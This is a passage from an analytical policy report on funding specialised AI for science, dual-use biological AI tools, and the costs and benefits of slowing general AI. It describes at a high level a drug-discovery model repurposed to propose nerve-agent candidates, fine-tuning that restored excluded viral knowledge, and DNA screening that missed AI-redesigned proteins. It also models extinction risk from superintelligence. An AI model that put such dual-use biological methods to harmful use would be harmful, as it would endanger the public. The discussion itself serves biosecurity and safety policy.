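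Much of the research is specialised. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that will share $159 million. Researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, and a team in Seattle will build tools for designing enzymes. A fusion company will simulate its demonstration machine. The department describes all of these as "Super Intelligence", though the term doesn't suit work such as an RNA database. IFP concludes from the mission's list of challenges that ordinary language models won't be enough and that many projects will need purpose-built models.

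Other parts of Genesis are much closer to the race. One of its challenges is to develop more efficient chips, partly for AI, and another is to build better data centres faster. The Department of Energy (2026) is also preparing new supercomputers with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia.

Frontier developers are also partners in the mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the first 24 organisations to sign agreements. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the mission's partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, some of it as computing credits and access to their models. The companies are subsidising science, but they could also benefit. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers at the national laboratories to use frontier models, and scientists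 who get used to free access may later pay for it.

In return, partners benefit from the department's data, expertise and facilities. The data may be worth more to them than any grant. Training a frontier company's next model on decades of unpublished federal measurements would probably make it better at science in general. The order requires strict controls on who can see the data, but leaves the rules on what companies may do with it to later agreements. A government that wanted to help science without helping the race could use those agreements to allow only specialised training.

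### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) provides up to £137 million, and its first mission is to be able, by 2030, to develop drugs ready for human trials within 100 days. The government has put £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how drug molecules attach to proteins. The government reasons that other sciences have no AlphaFold because they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of structures from which AlphaFold learned.

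Britain also gives researchers computing time specifically for narrow models. Under one scheme, a team can receive up to a million hours on a single chip, spread over many chips and six months. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for the hardware in Britain's largest AI supercomputer, that allows:

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This would be enough computing for a training run well over half the size of Evo 2's, but training Grok 4 took about 350 times this amount. Public computing on this scale can support excellent specialised models without bringing anyone near the frontier.

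However, the strategy's first objective is to develop "frontier capability in AI-driven science", which includes general-purpose research tools and agents. Ministers expect the drug mission to "necessarily push the boundaries of AI". They don't treat this as a drawback, because the strategy aims for scientific leadership and growth and isn't meant to slow AI development.

The European Commission launched the EU's programme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in November 2025 as a virtual institute with a €107 million pilot (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 2025). CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* also mentions €600 million for scientists' access to "gigafactories", the EU's planned large computing centres. According to DZS (2026), a Czech agency for international education, one branch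 of RAISE uses AI in science and another uses science to improve AI. Only the first branch would fit easily into a carve-out.

The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia were among the companies that also pledged support for RAISE in October 2026. According to the same article, Mistral, a French developer of general models, will work with the physics laboratory CERN on what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics. Horizon Europe, the research fund behind RAISE, separately offers €15 million for work on scaling up high-performance AI models under the name "EU Frontier AI Initiative" (Euresearch, *Topic Preview*, 2026).

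| | Genesis Mission | UK strategy | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | Up to £137 million | €107 million pilot |
| Main goal | Double the productivity of US science in ten years | Lead in AI-driven science, starting with drugs | Pool Europe's data, computing and researchers |
| Specialised work | Models of RNA, enzymes and fusion | Drug-binding data, computing for narrow models | Scientific datasets, a physics model |
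| Help for general AI | AI chips, data centres, use of frontier models | General research agents | A branch for improving AI itself |

None of these programmes tries to separate the two kinds of AI. They are also small compared with the $540 billion that Javorsky expects private investors to spend on superintelligence in 2026. Even if all $5 billion of Genesis went to frontier developers, it would add less than 1% to that sum. The political effect may matter more, since a government that describes cancer research as part of a race will find it harder to argue for slowing that race.

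### Paying for results

Most of this money pays researchers for their work, whether or not it succeeds. A government could instead promise to pay for a result. A *prize* rewards whoever first reaches a stated goal. An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody develops it.

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pay companies extra for early doses. In exchange, the companies had to keep supplying poor countries at a low price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They caution that nobody can know exactly what would have happened without the scheme. Because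 the vaccines were already far along in development when the donors made the commitment, the scheme is better evidence that such commitments get factories built than that they lead to discoveries.

A commitment of this kind could solve the problem that antibiotics like halicin earn too little to repay the cost of trials. England's health service already pays some antibiotic makers a fixed annual fee regardless of how much of the drug doctors prescribe, so a company can profit from a drug that hospitals keep in reserve.

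Prizes suit goals that many kinds of team might reach, but finding a winner can take years. The organisers of Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million in 2014 for a quick test to help doctors choose the right antibiotic, and found a winner in 2024. Teams must fund their own work in the meantime, which favours those with rich backers.

| Funding tool | When the funder pays | Who loses money if the work fails | What it suits |
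|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder | Datasets and early research |
| Milestone contract | After each agreed stage | Both | Tools with clear intermediate tests |
| Prize | After someone reaches the goal | The entrants | A clear goal with many possible routes |
| Purchase commitment | When the product arrives | The developer | Products that lack a profitable market |

The Genesis order permits prizes, and the department can also use flexible contracts that pay by milestone. Paying for results appeals to people who want cures and not AGI, because the government buys the cure. But it doesn't favour specialised AI, since a frontier company that reached the goal first with a general model would get the money and good publicity.

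A funder can prevent this through a prize's rules. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize has required entrants to use openly available models and run them on limited hardware. A drug prize could similarly cap the training compute behind an entry. The cap would make the prize less efficient if a large general model were the best way to find the drug, so the funder would have to decide how much speed to give up.

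Ordinary grants are probably still better than prizes or purchase orders for funding the datasets that specialised systems need most. Nobody would have won a prize for the first few thousand entries in the Protein Data Bank, and no single buyer would have ordered them.

### Competition and autonomous tools

A tool may also change after the government has paid for it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition will push developers to turn tools into agents.

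One reason people turn tools into agents is speed. If one trading program waits for a person to approve its trades and another makes them itself, the second will get better prices, and the owner of the first will soon remove the person. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which experiment to run next or how to use its computing time, instead of learning only from the data people give it, so it should become better even at the tool's original job.

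Recent developments in science support Branwen. The UK government observes that the leading edge of AI for science has moved "from prediction to action" in three years. Gusev and Bernal Neira had built their own research tools before they gave swarms of agents a topic and let them work on their own. The agents succeeded where the earlier tools had not, and one of the changes was that the two researchers were no longer involved in the process.

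The engineer Eric Drexler gives the best-known reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that companies can get very advanced abilities from a collection of separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. A service that designs a bridge doesn't need lasting goals of its own, and the customer has no reason to want a service that has them.

Drexler is right about many specialised systems. A weather model only has to produce a forecast, and letting it act in the world wouldn't make tomorrow's temperature easier to predict. Competition is also weaker where the law requires a person to decide, as it does for drug prescriptions. Branwen's argument is stronger for research, where choosing the next experiment is a large part of the work.

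But an agent doesn't have to be general. Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory built a mobile robot chemist that carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human help. It chose its own experiments, as Branwen would expect, but it could do only one kind of chemistry. Competition may well make specialised tools more autonomous while leaving them far from AGI. The pressure towards autonomy is more worrying for hybrids, because they contain a general model that can already do many other things once somebody lets it act.

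### Promised cures as a reason to race

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, thinks the promise of cures helps the race in another way. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because, if AGI will eventually solve disease and climate change, almost any investment or sacrifice today looks worthwhile. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate because he doubted people could coordinate to solve climate change and thought AI had a better chance.

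AI Now adds that promoters of earlier technical fixes had to show how their technology would work, whereas promoters of AGI can leave that for the AGI to figure out. It also argues that warnings about human extinction have much the same effect as promises of cures, because both make AI seem all-powerful and encourage governments to get it before their rivals. It compares the present with the 1980s, when the US government, fearing Japanese competition, spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed to meet its own goals.

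If governments expect AGI to make discoveries soon, they might also see less need to fund science in the ordinary way. There are some signs of this in US budget proposals. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office for AI and quantum computing in 2027, while proposing to cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that Genesis should add to the foundation's work, not replace it. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. The budget proposals don't show that promises about AI caused the proposed cuts, and Congress makes the final decision.

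The companies answer that the benefits are real. When OpenAI signed its agreement with the Department of Energy, it argued that if AI helps researchers to test more ideas and get reliable results sooner, the benefits will "compound" across society (OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025)). OpenAI wasn't replying to AI Now, which had written of the "shallowness" of existing models and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But OpenAI's results in mathematics the year after the agreement were a fairly good answer to the charge of shallowness, because a model that settles an 80-year-old conjecture isn't shallow in any useful sense.

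AI Now's point about justification still holds, because people can use a sincere promise to excuse too much. Someone who wants to cure cancer should ask whether the next $100 billion would help more if spent on data centres or on trials and data. Companies rarely make that comparison. But it is unfair to treat the promise as a pretext in every case. Amodei expects more from AI in medicine than almost anyone, and he has asked governments to slow frontier AI development.

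Specialised AI can support either side of this dispute. If people credit AlphaFold's success to "AI" in general, it strengthens the case for the race. If they know that AlphaFold was a narrow system and cheap to train, it becomes evidence that some of the promised benefits don't require a race. A government that funds specialised work can help by describing precisely what it has bought, for example by not calling a database "Super Intelligence".

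### A drug-discovery model turned to harm

The more serious objection to a carve-out is that some specialised systems are dangerous. Chemists and biologists call these systems *dual use*, meaning the same tool can serve good and harmful ends.

The standard example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. Its researchers used AI software to propose new drugs while avoiding toxic molecules. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, they tested what would happen if someone used the software to look for toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that in less than six hours the software produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

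The researchers made none of these molecules, and some of the predictions were surely wrong. Making a chemical weapon also takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. But the experiment is still troubling because so little had to change. The researchers had worked on drug discovery for years and admitted they had never seriously thought about misuse.

The danger could be greater in biology, because a virus, unlike a poison, can spread from person to person. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing biological tools could help design toxins, but that none could design a new virus, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. That September, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that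 16 of the designs worked.

These viruses can't infect people, and the scientists hope to use them against drug-resistant bacteria. The scientists also started from a simple virus that biologists have studied for decades. So the National Academies were not wrong about human viruses, but any claim about what biological models cannot do may need rechecking within months.

### Safeguards for biological models

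Most developers of biological models have added no protection against misuse. According to the International AI Safety Report, only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* and placed 13 in the group that most needed attention. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and change them. Frontier companies have done more. Also in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened the protections on their newest models because they could not rule out that these models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

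Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, which made the model poor at predicting how such viruses work. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Limits on training data therefore work best when the most sensitive data is also hard to obtain. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes several levels of control that would keep nearly all biological data open and strictly limit only the small part that would most help someone make a dangerous virus.

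Vetted access means a developer checks who people are before letting them use a tool. The Genesis order requires the "highest standards of vetting" for people who use its platform, though mainly to protect national security and valuable data. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, sees Genesis as a timely opportunity to update oversight of dual-use research, because the mission brings together models, large datasets and automated laboratories. The UK government has promised to consider biological security as it works out how scientists can safely use research agents. Vetting is practical for a tool on a government computer, but it doesn't help once someone has published the model.

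A further safeguard is possible after the design is finished, because most people who need synthetic DNA order it from specialist companies. These companies can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The checks work whichever AI model produced the design, or if no AI was involved.

DNA screening has limits too. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in Science, found that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The team gave the sensitive details to a biosecurity organisation that vets anyone who asks to see them.

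Governments have acted more slowly than the scientists. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise the US rules on DNA screening within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, promised to require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers. That requirement would not cover people without federal funding, who include most of those who might cause concern. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory for sellers in the EU, and US senators introduced a bill with a similar aim in early 2026.

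### Why a rule for general models is not enough

A law that covered only general models would miss nearly all of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess whether those models could help someone make biological weapons. Evo 2 is probably outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which would exempt its developers from this requirement. A compute threshold would do no better, because the software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was tiny.

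Slowing general AI would reduce the danger somewhat, because specialised tools are hard to use without training, and general agents that can operate them would let more untrained people use them. But it wouldn't stop experts, who can already use the tools without an agent.

The simplest solution is to keep the two problems in separate laws. A protein model could be exempt from limits on the race and still be subject to a biosecurity rule that depends on what it can do. Such a rule wouldn't need to cover many systems. Even among the 57 leading tools that RAND Europe and its partner assessed, 44 were outside the group of greatest concern, and a model that forecasts rain or identifies birdsong raises no such worry. University biologists would have to assess a few of their most powerful models before publishing them. This would take some time and make their work somewhat less open, which seems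 reasonable because a published model can't be recalled.

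## What a slowdown would cost, and how to count it

Even if a slowdown spared every specialised system, people would go on dying of diseases that more capable general AI might have helped to cure. Whether the slowdown would be justified depends on how many people would die this way and how much safer the delay would make everyone else.

### Piper on the costs of caution

When some people called for a moratorium on AI development, a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait for one. The journalist Kelsey Piper took this objection seriously in her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*.

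She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Someone who expects a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance it would come within years of such AI.

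Piper still wanted to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, reached the same conclusion.

Other readers disputed how much patients would lose from a slowdown. One said that medicine rarely runs short of researchers, and that trials and manufacturing would still take years. Another replied that if AGI arrived in 2035 and the trials took five years, patients would get the cure in 2040 instead of 2200. That is a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the cure would otherwise arrive in 2200. If specialised tools and ordinary research would have found it by 2060, AGI would bring it forward by 20 years instead of 160.

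A third reader saw little conflict between caution about AI and finding cures, because people were worried about language models and most medical AI was not a language model. The same reader admitted that a language model might one day automate medical research. Specialised tools can therefore preserve some of the benefits that would otherwise be lost in a slowdown, but probably not all of them.

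### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He had already observed in his 2014 book that the interests of present people favour speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book.

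His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

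This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom said in reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he did not mean a 97% risk was acceptable, since the model leaves out many important factors.

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose that safety research cuts this chance by a fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the expected years of life from launching after t years are:

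E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years they would gain. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or less, the model recommends launching at once.

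| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

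In the model, waiting is pointless if safety doesn't improve in the meantime, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly. The longest waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Launching can be the best choice even when the risk is still high. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is as soon as the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

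Bostrom then considers that people may care less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer, or dislike gambling with the years they already have. With middling values for all three, the wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to 1.1 years, and the wait for a 50% risk shrinks from 9.4 years to 8.4.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to build AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He repeated the idea on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2026, where, according to Shortform's episode summary, *#2525*, he said that slowing down briefly just before reaching superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubted that voluntary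 slowdowns were feasible.

### A death rate that is too high

One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of a short delay. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths annually. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is only 0.76% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young and would survive a delay of a few years.

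In the basic model, using a realistic death rate, which rises slowly as the people now alive grow older, lengthens the best wait from 8 months to roughly ten years for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The correction makes less difference in his fuller models, where impatience for a better life also favours an early launch.

Clinical trials would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures too, but this hardly affects the timing. Adding a ten-year wait for trials after the launch changes Bostrom's figure from 8 months to 9, because delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year.

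Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough, perhaps from AI short of AGI, could justify a much longer wait before launching AGI by lowering the death rate in the meantime. In one scenario he models, AGI already exists and has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. If the death rate fell immediately to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18. With a 20% risk, it would stay at 1.3 years, largely because he assumes that safety research slows after the first year or so.

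A commenter complained that Bostrom, though careful about almost everything else, never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation shows how much specialised tools could matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a slowdown delays advanced AI by D years, and that advanced AI would prevent L deaths a year once its cures were in use. Specialised tools would prevent a share s of those deaths anyway. The delay then costs D × L × (1 − s) lives. If N people are at risk from a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by:

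D × L × (1 − s) / N

A 5-year delay would lead to 150 million additional deaths if general AI could have prevented 30 million deaths a year (about half of all deaths) and specialised tools prevent none of them. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 1.8 percentage points to break even. If specialised tools deliver half the benefit, 0.9 points is enough.

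| Delay | Deaths prevented a year | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 days | 30 million | 0.13 points | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 30 million | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 10 million | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 5 years | 30 million | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 years | 62 million | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 14 years | 30 million | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The 126 days are Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day waiting period, and 14 years is roughly the time until the AI Futures Project's date of 2040.

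Nobody knows the value of s, because the evidence that specialised tools help is much stronger for designing molecules than for choosing targets. Under pacing, s would also include whatever today's general models can do, because they would stay in use. L is just as uncertain. It should count only deaths that would actually be prevented, so a cure that most patients can't get adds little.

Counting lives also ignores how many years each person loses. A person who would die of cancer at 75 might gain ten years from a cure, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40. Counted in years of life, the 1.8 points fall to about 0.5. But if the cures included Bostrom's rejuvenation, each person would lose more than a thousand years, and the figure would return to about 1.8.

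A 1.8-point reduction requires a larger proportional cut when the starting risk is lower. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If he is right, safety work would have to reduce the risk by only 0.7% of its current level each year for a five-year delay to break even. The required reduction would be about 4% a year if the starting risk were 10%, and 39% a year if it were 2%.

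If the risk is only 1%, no delay could reduce it by 1.8 points. A five-year delay could then break even only if specialised tools delivered nearly half the benefit. So the value of s matters most to people who think the risk is a few per cent or less. Someone who agrees with Irving has good reason to accept a delay even if specialised tools deliver nothing, as long as the delay makes AI at least slightly safer.

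### Whether delay makes AI safer

Time alone doesn't reduce the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that safe development depends on: learning to build more capable AI safely, telling how risky a new system is, and holding back when necessary. A slowdown provides only the third. If nobody used the time for the other two, the result would be the one in the top row of Bostrom's table, where waiting achieves nothing.

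Amodei hopes for a large reduction in risk within a year or two, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Both could be right, since a large reduction may still leave a lot of risk. By the break-even calculation, a slowdown only has to reduce the risk modestly, which is easier than making it very small.

A badly designed pause could also increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. Work might also move to less careful developers or to the military.

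He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Most of the people who decide when to end it will be neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait without much personal risk. When the date they chose arrives, their successors may have the same reason to postpone it again. He thinks this is most likely with an international ban and much less likely when a single leading company pauses, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

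wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason for the same worry. Progress has depended on a huge flow of investment, and if a pause scared investors away, it might be hard to start again. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

One commenter answered Bostrom that a real pause would end when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Such agreement might never come. If a five-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 50 years, its average length would be 9.5 years, and the break-even reduction would rise from 1.8 points to 3.5. But some of the extra time would make AI safer, and specialised tools would have decades to improve.

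### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

The healthy and the sick have conflicting interests in a slowdown, which the averages don't show. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. A five-year delay would therefore improve her chances of survival if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.35 percentage points, even if AI could have prevented every other cause of death. For a patient with a 20% chance of dying each year, whom AI could have saved, the reduction would have to be more than about 67 points.

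Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would then have a reason to hurry. This argument is convincing for the sick but weaker for the poor, who go without many existing treatments. One of Piper's readers asked why the companies that owned advanced AI would share its benefits any better.

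Another of her readers asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash that killed everyone. A different reader thought some people might, if the destination were a world without disease or poverty, but pointed out that AI would put everyone on the plane, willing or not. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström makes this lack of choice his main complaint about Bostrom's paper. He thinks developers should get the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

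Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that an analysis of the risks of surgery can inform a patient without taking the decision away. But humanity isn't one patient, and a few companies could make this decision for everyone. Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone's death would be worth a chance to live to 1,000.

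Consent is a problem for delay as well, because patients who would die during a slowdown haven't agreed to it either. Whether the two cases are equivalent depends partly on whether delaying a cure harms people or only fails to help them. One commenter on Bostrom's paper called delayed medical progress a forgone benefit. Another compared a law against faster AI to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The surgeon comparison fits a treatment that already exists better than one nobody has invented, particularly if inventing it would endanger other people.

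Adding up expected deaths also fails to distinguish a chance that everyone dies from the certainty that some people die. A commenter imagined a deal that killed 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call this monstrous, but Bostrom's simplest model scores it the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are sensible, but the calculation includes neither. The break-even sum likewise treats a 1.8% chance of killing everyone as exactly as bad as 150 million certain deaths.

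### Better lives and future people

Deaths are only part of the harm from delay. Piper also mentions hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty and tens of billions of animals on factory farms. If the other benefits of advanced AI were worth as much as the lives it saved, the break-even reduction would double to about 3.7 points. Counting AI's harms short of catastrophe, such as mass unemployment, would lower that figure again.

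Including future generations has a much larger effect on the sum. If N counts everyone alive now plus 100 billion people who might live later, a five-year delay breaks even at about 0.14 points instead of 1.8. A commenter tested a milder version on Bostrom's model by assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

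Commenters disagreed about whether people care this much about the future. One pointed to climate policy and plans to store nuclear waste for centuries. Another replied that birth rates are falling and emissions keep rising, so most people seem to care more about those alive today. But the 10% sacrifice is fairly small, and many parents would probably accept it for their grandchildren.

Concern for the future can also be a reason not to delay, because advanced AI might help to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If AI would remove a 0.1% yearly chance of such a disaster killing everyone, a five-year delay would need to reduce the risk from AI by an extra 0.5 percentage points, however many future people are counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these background dangers against the danger from AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a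 few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. On that view, it makes sense to wait only while each extra year removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else.
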